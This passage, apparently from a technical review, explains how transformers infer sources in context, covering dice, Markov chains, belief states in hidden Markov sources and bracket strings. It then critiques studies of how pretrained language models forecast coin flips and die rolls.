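To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers suppressed only the part of the six directions that the three properties could predict. At every layer, the damage was nearly the same as when they suppressed the full set. This is a fairly weak test for dice, because the properties explain so much of the variation that the reduced set of directions probably differs little from the full one. The test can fail, however, as it did in one early layer of the Markov-chain model, where suppressing the reduced set caused only about 10 per cent damage, compared with more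 than 115 per cent for the full set.

### Whether the separation is a coincidence

In a space of 128 dimensions, almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular. A random plane overlaps with the task subspace by only 2/128, or 1.6 per cent, on average. It may therefore mean very little that the hidden states for unseen dice are nearly perpendicular to the task subspace. The six directions don't resolve this objection, because the researchers searched for them only among perpendicular directions.

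Yan and colleagues addressed the objection with the Markov-chain model. They searched for the two directions that matter most for predicting unseen chains, this time without restricting where the directions could lie. In the trained model, the overlap between these directions and the task subspace was about 15 per cent in the first layer and 8 per cent in the second. From the third layer on, it was between 0.4 and 2.5 per cent, which is within the normal range for random planes.

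The training history gives the best reason to think that the separation is learned. At a middle layer, the overlap was between 8 and 14 per cent for roughly the first 3,000 steps, five to nine times the chance level. It then fell to chance as the model learned to predict unseen chains. If the separation came only from the size of the space, it should have been there from the beginning. Suppressing these directions also harms the predictions for unseen chains, whereas suppressing random directions barely harms them.

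This is a good reply to the claim that the directions are arbitrary, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Chance-level overlap is expected both if the model keeps the two kinds of information apart and if it places them without regard to each other. Showing that training actively pushes them apart would require an overlap clearly below chance, and the measured overlap was not that low.

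The task subspace also contains information about which known chains an unseen chain resembles. Transition frequencies predicted the position in this plane with an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random perpendicular directions. Similar information in the dice model's task subspace may explain why suppressing it removes 12.1 per cent of the gain on unseen dice.

Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute the separation to interference. If the model also stored running frequencies in the task subspace, they would distort the weights on the major dice and worsen its forecasts for 90 per cent of its training data. Training would therefore push the frequencies into other directions. This explanation fits the timing, but the researchers have not proved it or explained in detail how the model uses the frequencies to forecast rolls of a new die.

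## What changes when rolls depend on earlier rolls

In the dice source, the last roll affects the forecast just as every earlier roll does, by adding one to a count. In language, the latest word usually matters far more than a word from a hundred tokens earlier. Researchers therefore train models on sources with more and more dependence between tokens and check which of the dice findings still hold.

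### From counts to pair counts

The simplest such source is a first-order Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. Yan and colleagues use chains with six symbols. The latent is a table of transition probabilities with one row for each possible current token, and they draw each row in the same way as a die's probabilities. In effect, the chain has six dice, and the latest face determines which one is rolled next.

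To infer this table, a predictor needs to know which tokens followed which. Let $m_{ab}$ be the number of times $b$ has followed $a$, and $m_a$ the number of times anything has followed $a$. If the current token is $a$, the counterpart of the count rule is

$$P(x_{t+1}=b\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{m_{ab}+1}{m_a+6}.$$

Suppose the rolls so far are 2, 5, 2, 3, 2, 5, 2. The latest roll is a two, and the earlier twos were followed by a five, a three and a five. The rule gives a five a probability of 3/9, a three 2/9, and each other face, including two, 1/9. The count rule for a single die would give another two a probability of 5/13, because four of the seven rolls are twos.

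The full table has 36 pair counts, but the forecast for the next roll uses only the six in the row for the current face. The other rows are needed when a different face comes up. They also help in recognising a known chain, because every transition in the context is evidence for or against each chain in the pool. With Markov chains, a model should therefore infer more from the context than its next forecast uses, whereas with independent dice rolls the two were nearly the same information.

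### How attention finds the right row

A transformer can collect one row of the table with two attention layers. In the first, each position attends to the previous position and copies its token. In the example, the vector for each five then records both "five" and "preceded by two". In the second layer, the current position compares its own token with the recorded predecessors and gives each match a high score. Three positions match, and averaging their tokens gives 2/3 for a five and 1/3 for a three. As with dice, the model can't recover the number of observations from the average alone, but it can get that number from the amount of attention left for a start token.

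Feder and Urbanke credit the mechanistic evidence for this circuit to Edelman and colleagues (2024), who studied chains with independently drawn rows in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The statistical version averages over what followed all earlier occurrences. It repeats the search at every position, so the model can estimate a new chain without holding the whole transition table in one hidden state.

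### Where the forecast takes over

The difference between what a model infers and what it forecasts shows up in the interaction. This is the share of the explained variation that is not explained by separate contributions from the source and the latest token. Yan and colleagues measured it for Markov chains in the same way as for dice.

| Layer | Dice | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
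| 2 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.420 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.512 |

Independent rolls can't produce the high values in the last two rows, because the right forecast for a known die is the same whichever face came up last. In a Markov chain, the forecast depends jointly on the chain and the latest roll. For example, one chain might give a six a probability of 0.8 after a one and 0.2 after a two, while another does the opposite. The probability of a six then averages 0.5 for each chain and 0.5 after each of the two faces. A forecast built from separate contributions of the chain and the latest roll would therefore be 0.5 in all four cases, instead of the correct 0.8 or 0.2.

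If the last layer contained only the forecast, the interaction between chain and latest token would account for roughly 0.59 of the variation. The measured share is 0.51. The estimate comes from the experiment's three chains and six possible latest tokens, which give 18 independently drawn forecasts. In a grid of 18 unrelated values, differences between chains account on average for 2/17 of the variation, differences between tokens for 5/17, and the interaction for the remaining 10/17, or about 0.59.

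Yan and colleagues' regression on the chain, the latest token and the output logits supports the same explanation, because the logits accounted for nearly all of the interaction in the late layers. The identity of the chain explained about 70 per cent of the variation left over by the other two predictors in the third and fourth layers, where its share was largest, and about 42 per cent in the sixth. The additive description of the hidden state, with one vector for the source and one for the latest token, therefore still holds for Markov chains in the early and middle layers but fails near the output.

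### Chains with a longer memory

The order of a Markov chain is the number of preceding tokens that affect the next one. The transition table for a chain of order three with eight symbols has 512 rows, one for each possible run of three tokens. Yan and colleagues repeated their analysis for orders up to five with eight symbols and up to ten with two symbols.

Grouping the hidden states by chain and latest token, as before, now leaves 77 per cent of the variation unexplained at order five with eight symbols, and 90 per cent at order ten with two. When the researchers grouped the states by chain and as many of the latest tokens as the order requires, these figures fell to 2 and 8 per cent. This grouping fits less well at orders three and five with two symbols, where 17 to 18 per cent remains unexplained and the interaction is still 0.20.

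Wider windows also make the test easier to pass, because they divide the sequences into more groups. With three chains, there are 24 groups at order three with two symbols, 3,072 at order ten with two symbols, and more than 98,000 at order five with eight symbols. A group that contains a single sequence has no variation around its own average, so very fine grouping automatically lowers the unexplained share. The weights on the known chains are better evidence. Yan and colleagues checked these for orders one to three with eight symbols. On a distance scale from zero to one, the weights were 0.12 to 0.13 from the true posterior at all three orders, compared with 0.66 for random weights. The best match at order three was one layer deeper than at orders one and two, which they attribute to the extra computation needed to collect statistics on longer runs of tokens.

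At higher orders, models also switch from recognising known chains to following the count rule, and they do so with fewer minor chains in the training pool. With eight symbols and longer training, the switch comes at about 360 minor chains for order one, 70 for order two and 10 for order three. Yan and colleagues note that their theorem predicts this direction, because higher-order chains can vary in more ways. But the count rule has less data for each row at higher orders. At order three, a sequence of 192 tokens has fewer than 200 transitions from which to estimate 512 rows, so the rule gives nearly uniform forecasts. At orders two and three, the models' loss on unseen chains stayed close to that of a uniform forecast throughout the context. The switch there mostly shows that the models stopped relying on known chains, and is only weak evidence that they learned new ones. With two symbols,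 the rule remains useful up to higher orders, but by order ten it has 1,024 rows to estimate.

### When the source itself changes state

In all the sources so far, the latent stays the same throughout a sequence. Suppose instead that a croupier rolls one of the three example dice (fair, loaded on one, loaded on six) and may secretly swap it before each new roll. The croupier keeps the current die with probability 0.9 and switches to each of the other two with probability 0.05. This is a hidden Markov source, and the die in use is its hidden state.

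The best forecast depends on the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called the belief state. If $\eta$ is the belief state written as a row of numbers, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $x$, then Bayes' rule gives the new belief state after token $x$ as

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

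where the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. The posterior over a fixed pool of dice is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

Swapping dice makes the order of the rolls matter. If the die stays the same, a one followed by a six leaves the two loaded dice equally probable, at 0.39 each. If the croupier may swap dice, the die loaded on six has a probability of 0.45 and the die loaded on one only 0.34, because the six is more recent evidence about the current die. The counts of each face no longer determine these probabilities. The belief state also never settles completely on one die. However long a run of ones lasts, the probability of the die loaded on one stays below about 0.96, because the croupier may have just swapped dice.

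In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside trained transformers. Their first source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each token moves every point according to the update rule. Applying the three moves repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the model's final hidden state to the correct belief state, and the mapped points closely reproduced the fractal.

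The result held when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from arbitrary data. The pattern also became sharper during training. But Mess3 has the same confound as dice. With three states and three tokens, the forecast determines the belief state, so a final layer that contained only the forecast would show much the same pattern.

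The second source avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is one if the first two differ and zero if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be zero or one whatever the first was, so the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. This source has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast.

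Here no single layer, including the final one, represented the belief states well. The researchers recovered them only by joining the hidden states of all layers into one long vector. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. The model therefore contains information about the source beyond its next forecast, which the dice experiment could not show.

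This information does not need to reach the final layer, because nothing after that layer can pass it on to later positions. It is less clear why the belief states are spread over several layers. Part of the improvement from joining the layers may come from giving the linear map more inputs. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the task does not require the linear form that training produced. They tested whether the model contains belief states, but not whether it updates them by Bayes' rule.

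### Approximating a step-by-step update

The update rule processes tokens one at a time, while attention processes all earlier tokens at once. This difference doesn't matter for a fixed die, because the evidence is a simple sum over the rolls. If the die might be swapped between rolls, the evidence is no longer a simple sum. In the croupier example, the possible swap moves each die's probability 15 per cent of the way back towards 1/3 before the next roll.

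An attention head can approximate this by giving older rolls less weight. If the weight falls by 15 per cent with each step back, a one followed by a six gives odds of 1.27 to 1 in favour of the die loaded on six over the die loaded on one. The correct odds are 1.33 to 1. A roll from 20 steps back would keep about 4 per cent of its weight. The model could still attend to that roll, but the roll would have almost no effect on the best forecast.

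Later layers can correct some of the error in such an approximation, and longer training can make the approximation more accurate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. The error of a linear probe for the belief states fell steadily during training, roughly following a power law, and the models' excess prediction loss fell similarly.

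In a run of 100 million steps, another model's probe error fell for some tens of millions of steps, rose again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the Bayesian posterior exactly, so its hidden states pass close to the correct arrangement before converging on a nearby one that it can produce. A simple model of this process reproduces the shape of the error curve but doesn't fit its numbers. The evidence for the reversal is a single run. The parallel improvement in probe error and loss is a correlation, so better belief states may not have caused the better forecasts.

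### Structure that several contexts share

The pair-count rule treats the rows of a transition table as unrelated, so it doesn't use what follows a two to predict what follows a five. Language has many regularities that hold across contexts, and Feder and Urbanke built Markov chains with regularities of this kind. One of them combines two independent chains, the first with two states and the second with eight. The model receives a single label for each of the 16 combinations of states. The labels are randomly reassigned for every sequence, and the model isn't shown the assignment, which the researchers call the encoding.

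A predictor that ignores the structure has to estimate 16 rows with 15 free probabilities each, or 240 numbers, while the two separate chains have only 58. To use the smaller number, a predictor has to work out which labels share a state in one of the chains. There are about 259 million distinguishable ways to divide up the labels, and the Bayesian predictor averages over all of them. Over 1,024 predictions, not knowing the encoding adds 27.5 bits to its total loss, just under the 27.95 bits needed to single out one of 259 million possibilities.

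Feder and Urbanke trained models of three sizes on this source, twice each. The table gives their regret after 1,024 tokens.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret, run 1 (bits) | Regret, run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
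| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The Bayesian predictor's regret is 0.038 bits, and that of one that ignores the two-chain structure is 0.124. The two-layer models therefore do about as well as if they had learned ordinary pair counts. The eight-layer models almost reach the optimum. Their gap from it is largest at around 256 tokens, where it is 0.022 to 0.025 bits. Feder and Urbanke point out that by then the context has ruled out many encodings but does not yet identify one, so the average over encodings is hardest to imitate.

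The eight-layer models differ from the two-layer models in more than depth, so the comparison doesn't show that this source needs eight layers. The eight-layer models also have hidden states four times as wide, about 48 times as many weights, and a different learning-rate schedule. They trained on four times as many sequences as the first two-layer models, but quadrupling the training lowered the two-layer regret by only about 0.015 bits, so more training alone is not enough to close the gap. The effects of the additional layers and the additional width remain confounded. Results also vary by chance, since the two four-layer runs with the longer training differed only in their random seed and ended with regrets of 0.107 and 0.056 bits.

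There is still a good theoretical reason to expect depth to help. Feder and Urbanke suggest that a model has to collect the pair counts first, then compare labels to find which belong together, and then combine the counts of those that do. In Raj and Reddy's theory, deep models have an advantage when a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, as it does here but not with ordinary dice. Using a known structure is much easier than discovering one in context. When the researchers used a fixed encoding for two chains of eight states each, so that a model could learn it during training, a two-layer model came within 0.01 bits of the optimum after 1,024 tokens.

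The fixed encoding also makes predictions worse when it is wrong. Feder and Urbanke permuted the labels in test sequences, with no indication to the model, so that the tokens no longer split into two independent chains under the encoding it had learned. For one setting, they calculated that a predictor that kept using the old encoding would have a regret of 2.237 bits however long the context. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's regret was 2.309 bits and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299. The closeness of these values is good evidence that the transformer kept using the structure it was trained on, much as a predictor with a pool of three dice can't adapt fully to a fourth.

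Another source tests whether models use evidence from one context in another. All 64 rows of its transition table favour the same tokens to some degree, but the favoured tokens change from sequence to sequence. When a token appears for the first time, its own row of pair counts is empty, so the pair-count rule would give a uniform forecast. In one setting after 64 tokens, the transformer beat a uniform forecast by 0.793 bits and the Bayesian predictor beat it by 0.799. A transformer trained on a control source whose rows had no shared preference gained less than 0.0005 bits. Each model thus used the other rows only when they were informative.

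A model may also have to infer which kind of source produced the sequence. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the users in a language model's training data as separate sources, so that a belief state would cover both the user and the current hidden state. Feder and Urbanke tested forecasts on a simpler mixture of three families of Markov chains. After four tokens, the forecasts of two-layer models were about 0.02 bits worse than those of the Bayesian mixture. Four-layer models, which were again wider as well, reduced the gap to 0.005 and 0.003 bits in two runs on the same training sequences.

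### Nested brackets

In a balanced string of brackets, every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, which may be any distance back. For their last source, Yan and colleagues take a string of ten matched pairs as the latent and scatter its 20 brackets, in order, among random digits. At each position, the next bracket has a 25 per cent chance of replacing the digit. For example, `(()())` might become `0 1 ( 0 0 ( 1 ) 0 ( 1 ) 0 )`. No fixed number of the most recent tokens is enough to predict the next bracket, so this source has no finite order.

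The task-vector account fails here because the latent string alone doesn't determine the forecast. The next bracket also depends on how far the sequence has progressed through the string, which can't be inferred from the last few tokens. Yan and colleagues report that the latent string and the last three brackets together explain the hidden state well at some bracket positions but leave nearly all of its variation unexplained at others, where the next bracket depends on a distant match.

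They then tested whether the model summarises the context as the number of brackets still open. The number of open brackets left 58 to 84 per cent of the variation unexplained, depending on the layer, whereas the full sequence of earlier brackets left only 2 to 4 per cent. After seven brackets there are 35 possible sequences but only four possible numbers of open brackets. A probe that first reduced the final hidden state to two numbers identified the correct sequence 98.6 per cent of the time.

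These measurements are hard to reconcile with the first one as described. At a given bracket position, the latent string determines all the earlier brackets, so grouping hidden states by the string must explain at least as much as grouping them by the earlier brackets, which explains about 97 per cent. The high unexplained shares therefore can't mean that the hidden state varies freely once the string is known, at least between the 7th and 18th brackets, the range of the second measurement. The comparison with the number of open brackets is clearer.

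Yan and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the full history because the source has no compact summary. Whether it has one depends on the training pool. If all 16,796 balanced strings of this length were equally likely, the best forecast would need only the number of brackets so far and the number still open. For example, there are 14 ways to have one bracket open after seven, and after each, the next bracket is an opening one with probability 297/429, or 0.69. Shai and colleagues make a related point by describing bracket strings as a hidden Markov source with an infinite chain of states. A source can therefore have a short summary even if it has no finite order, as the croupier's dice do.

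When the pool of strings is small, a model that has memorized it benefits from keeping every bracket, because the exact history shows which strings are still possible. The measurement of open brackets used 64 strings, and in a pool that small, seven brackets would often narrow the possibilities to one or two. To find out whether transformers also keep the full history when a count is enough, researchers would need to train one model on a small pool and another on all 16,796 strings, then compare their hidden states.

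## What pretrained language models do with coins and dice

The models so far learned from sources that researchers built, so the researchers knew which prior to compare them with. For a model pretrained on text, they have to infer the prior from the model's forecasts. The training text presumably includes gambling stories, statistics exercises and lists of flips that people made up, and many of those lists don't behave like flips of one fixed coin. Researchers therefore can't assume that the model treats a list of flips as coming from a coin.

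The outcomes are also ordinary words, which may span several tokens. Some tokenisers have a single token for "heads" but split "tails" into "t" and "ails", which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the training data contained too few examples of "tails". To get the probability of a split word, they multiply the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(\text{tails}\mid\text{prompt})=P(\text{t}\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{ails}\mid\text{prompt},\text{t}).$$

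The method of rescaling the two probabilities also matters. If a model assigns a probability of 0.010 to heads and 0.002 to tails, dividing each by their sum yields 0.83 and 0.17. Applying a softmax to them, as some earlier work did, yields 0.502 and 0.498, which hides the strong preference for heads.

### Stating the bias and showing the flips

Gupta and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, along with instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. They also tested Pythia, a series of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by the standards of 2026. They averaged their results over the 50 prompt wordings to reduce the influence of any one phrasing.

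They measured errors by total variation distance, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\delta(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

Total variation distance is zero when the distributions are identical and one when they have no outcome in common. For a coin, it is the difference between the two probabilities of heads, so if a forecast gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.5. In the earlier example of 12 die rolls, the count rule's forecast and the pool rule's are 0.18 apart. Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance stays finite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that can happen.

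Every model favoured heads before any flips. The researchers then stated the bias in the prompt with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The models without instruction tuning mostly ignored this and gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent whatever the stated figure. A model that always gives 70 per cent is exactly right for a coin with that bias, so a small error near 70 per cent doesn't show that the model used the stated figure. The instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated bias was 0 or 100 per cent, but they also favoured heads. Larger Pythia models were no better than smaller ones.

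Showing the models flips worked much better. Three flips in the prompt reduced the error considerably, although some remained after 100. Part of that error is unavoidable, because the researchers compared the forecasts with the coin's true bias, which no predictor can know from a limited number of flips. For a 20 per cent coin, the count rule's forecast would be off by 0.12 on average after three flips and by 0.03 after 100. Size didn't help here either, and the 12-billion-weight Pythia model mostly had larger errors than the smaller Pythia models.

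*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why flips outweigh a stated bias. It compares two measures of a model's belief, the probability of heads as the next token and the model's answer when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-token probability moved by 0.74 for each unit of change in the proportion of heads among 64 listed flips, but by only 0.01 for each unit of change in a rate reported by a source. The answers to the question showed the opposite pattern. In the three smallest models, they followed stated information fairly well but moved by only 0.02 to 0.32 with the listed flips. A model can therefore use a stated bias when it answers a question but hardly use it when it predicts the next flip, and Gupta and colleagues measured next-flip predictions.

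### A coin that changes halfway

The most informative sequence in Gupta and colleagues' experiments has 100 flips. The first 50 come from a coin with a 0.75 probability of heads, and the last 50 from a coin with a 0.25 probability. The count rule gives all flips equal weight, so its forecast would typically fall only to about 0.5 by the end. The models adapted faster. To describe this, the researchers used a discounted update with running weights $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails:

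$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad P(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Each bracket is one if the latest flip matches and zero otherwise. If both weights start at one and the discount $\gamma$ is one, this is the count rule. If $\gamma$ is below one, each new flip reduces the weight of the prior and all earlier flips, so a flip $k$ steps back counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as the latest one. The total weight never grows much beyond $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is effectively the number of flips a late forecast depends on.

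| Model | Fitted discount | Effective number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.327 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.491 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.309 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.466 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.878 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.911 | 11.2 |

With Llama-3.1-8B's discount, the forecast ten flips after the change would average 0.39, compared with 0.66 for the count rule. Gupta and colleagues describe such behaviour as local Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but "slight" understates the discount in half of these models, whose late forecasts depend on two flips or fewer. Such forecasts keep varying even when the coin's bias is fixed. For a coin with a 0.75 probability of heads, the instruction-tuned Llama model's forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 0.26,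 however long the context.

The fitted discounts are also in tension with the paper's main conclusion that most deviations come from poor priors and not from faulty updates. With a discount of 0.88, the prior loses 99 per cent of its weight within 37 flips, and much sooner with the lower discounts. The prior can therefore explain bad forecasts at the beginning of a sequence but not at flip 80. By then, the deviation from the count rule is explained by the discount, which is part of the update.

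Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning generally lowers the discount, but their results include only three pairs of models, and the discount rises in the Mistral pair. The coin also changes during the test sequence, so the fitted discount may partly reflect a response to that change. The same model might forget less if the coin stayed the same.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether attention explains the updates. They put flips from one coin in the middle of the sequence and flips from another around them, then measured how much attention each part received. Attention had almost no correlation with how extreme the forecast was under the exact posterior (0.02 and −0.03 for the two parts). They report that models gave relatively more attention to flips that were more likely to change the forecast, but that the amount of attention was largely unrelated to the forecast's quality.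 A head that counts by attending equally to all flips, like the one built by hand earlier, would also give no correlation, so the result doesn't show that attention is irrelevant.

### The same models with dice

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with dice. They told the models that dice land on a given face a given percentage of the time, then had them complete "I rolled a die and it landed on" with a number from one to six. For each percentage, they averaged over 300 trials, using 50 wordings for each of the six faces.

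As with coins, adding rolls to the prompt improved the forecasts of models both with and without instruction tuning. For stated biases, the models without instruction tuning generally did better than the instruction-tuned ones on dice, though they did worse on coins. They also gained more from the rolls in the prompt.

The models without instruction tuning did best when the stated bias was 50 to 60 per cent. A model that ignored the statement would do best near 17 per cent, where all six target dice are fair, so these models did respond to it. They may have used the percentage. A simpler explanation is that mentioning a face in the prompt made them repeat it about half the time, whatever the percentage, which would also explain why they did worse at higher percentages. The appendix doesn't separate these explanations. It also has no sequence in which the die changes, so there are no fitted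 discounts for dice.

### Patterns and the gambler's fallacy

Earlier experiments found that large models often don't treat the flips in a list as independent. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (ICLR 2024) studied OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, mainly one version of GPT-3.5. Bigelow and colleagues asked for flips of a coin with a stated probability of tails and collected 200 sequences of 50 flips at each of 13 probabilities.

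The share of tails roughly followed the stated probability, and in GPT-4 it followed it closely. But the sequences were too regular. Their averages varied less than those of real flips, and long runs of one side were too rare. People make the same mistake when they invent random sequences, and it is known as the gambler's fallacy. Bigelow and colleagues could partly reproduce it with a rule that looks only at the last five flips. If $p$ is the stated probability of tails and $\bar x$ is the share of tails among those five, the probability that the next flip is tails is

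$$P(\text{tails})=2p-\bar x,$$

cut off at zero and one. With $p=0.51$ and four tails in the last five flips, it is 0.22. The correct forecast is 0.51, because the prompt has already stated the bias. The rule moves the forecast away from the side that has come up most, while the count rule would move it towards that side. When the researchers asked for a 50 per cent coin, most models mainly alternated heads and tails.

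Bigelow and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 repeating patterns of flips, such as heads, tails, tails. When the context was short, it continued with seemingly random flips. After more repetitions, one version of the model abruptly began giving nearly all its probability to continuations that fit the pattern. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether the sequence was random, it showed similar switches for nine patterns. They conclude that the model selects the most probable explanation instead of averaging over explanations, as the Bayesian predictor does.

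A predictor that averages over a fair coin and one repeating pattern also switches sharply, so a sharp switch is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in the pattern's favour, so the pattern's weight follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 6 to 94 per cent within eight such flips, whatever the prior. A switch would have to be faster than that to rule out averaging.

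Repeating patterns show how much a pretrained model's prior differs from one that contains only coins. If heads, tails, tails has repeated ten times, a model that uses only the counts would give heads a one in three chance, while one that uses the pattern would predict heads with near certainty. A model trained on text is therefore often right to use the order of the flips.

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which models generated random numbers, and 10 of 11 failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate request. Separate requests with the same prompt are repeated draws from a single forecast, so this failure is much like the failure to follow a stated bias. When a model writes many numbers in one response, earlier numbers influence later ones, as in the gambler's fallacy. *The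 Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a preference for the number 42, probably because it is common in training data.

### Testing whether forecasts respect exchangeability

If a model treats flips as coming from one fixed but unknown coin, their order should not affect its forecasts. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this called the martingale property:

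$$P(x_{n+1}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{n+k}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\quad\text{for every }k\ge1.$$

The right-hand side averages over the flips that the model might generate in between. The count rule has this property. After three heads in four flips, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Generating another head raises the forecast to 5/7, and generating a tail lowers it to 4/7. The average is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23$, so generating a flip leaves the forecast unchanged on average. Falck and colleagues call a failure of this property an "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its forecast, on average, based on data it made up.

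In one experiment, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4 continued a list of 50 coin flips. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left that range more often. When the list contained numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of flips, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

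The failures on long continuations are less damaging than those on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues explain, even a small chance of a model going off course at each step accumulates. A 1 per cent chance per flip becomes 22 per cent over 25 flips and 63 per cent over 100. The researchers therefore relied mostly on short continuations and removed outliers.

Passing the test, on the other hand, doesn't establish that a model ignores order. The discounted update also has the martingale property. If its current forecast for heads is $f$ and its total weight is $s=\alpha+\beta$, the average forecast after one generated flip is

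$$\frac{\gamma s f+f}{\gamma s+1}=f.$$

A forecasting rule with a discount factor below one gives recent flips more weight than old ones, so order matters. This becomes clear over a long continuation, where the forecast keeps moving a fixed fraction of the way towards each generated flip and can stop only at zero or one. Every sequence the rule generates must therefore eventually become all heads or all tails.

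Another test by Falck and colleagues is better suited to detecting a discount. They measured how much the share of heads varied between continuations, which shows how uncertain the model is about the coin. This variation should shrink at a predictable rate as the model sees more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate. A discount would slow the shrinking because it limits how much evidence the model can accumulate, but the researchers didn't fit one.

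### Counts and forecasts in Qwen2.5

Chlon and colleagues accept that pretrained models fail such tests but argue that the failures add little to the log loss. They call models Bayesian "in expectation" because the forecast averaged over many orderings may be close to the Bayesian one even if the forecast for each ordering isn't.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, shuffling 16 observations produced a variance of 0.0051 in the forecast (a standard deviation of 0.07), about 70 times the largest value in the small coin models trained from scratch. Near an even forecast, this variance adds about 0.015 bits per flip to the log loss. Changing the position information so that it no longer showed where each observation stood in the list reduced the variance by a factor of 21 but raised the log loss by 3 per cent. Position information therefore causes most of the order effect in this model.

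After 256 symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were 0.020 bits from the Bayesian ones when the sequence used two different symbols, and 0.039 bits when it used four. The 14-billion-weight version was closer. These figures include a correction that mixes 1 per cent of a uniform forecast into the model's own. Chlon and colleagues point out that this is a weak test, because almost any sensible rule gives the same forecast after 256 symbols.

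Short contexts are more informative. After four observations of a four-symbol source, the order-averaged forecast was 0.12 bits from the Bayesian forecast and about 0.88 bits from the raw frequencies. Raw frequencies are easy to beat because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared, and at least one symbol was missing from 98 per cent of these contexts. The comparison shows that the model gives unseen symbols some probability. The count rule, which has a different prior from the Bayesian forecast, fitted about as well.

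Chlon and colleagues also used a linear probe to look for counts inside the model. The probe recovered the number of ones and the sequence length almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9998. Both quantities tend to grow along a sequence, which makes them easy to predict together. The frequency of ones doesn't tend to grow in this way, and its $R^2$ was lower, at 0.90 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B.

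The most detailed measurement used layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B and sequences built from three symbols. The researchers appended one symbol and measured how the probe's estimate of each count changed. The count of the appended symbol rose by 1.016, 0.986 or 1.002, depending on the symbol, and the other counts changed by at most 0.020. The hidden state at this early layer therefore contains something close to a running tally. However, this result isn't independent of the probe's accuracy, because any probe that estimates the counts correctly before and after a new symbol must show that symbol's count rising by about one.

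To test whether the model uses this information, they took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied four directions of the hidden state from the first prompt's run into the second's. This moved the second prompt's output 88 per cent of the way to the first's at layer 24, and 85 per cent at layer 26. Copying random directions had almost no effect. The four directions clearly affect the forecast, but both layers are late in the network, where the hidden state may already hold a nearly finished forecast, as in the dice model of Yan and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses the tally at layer 3.

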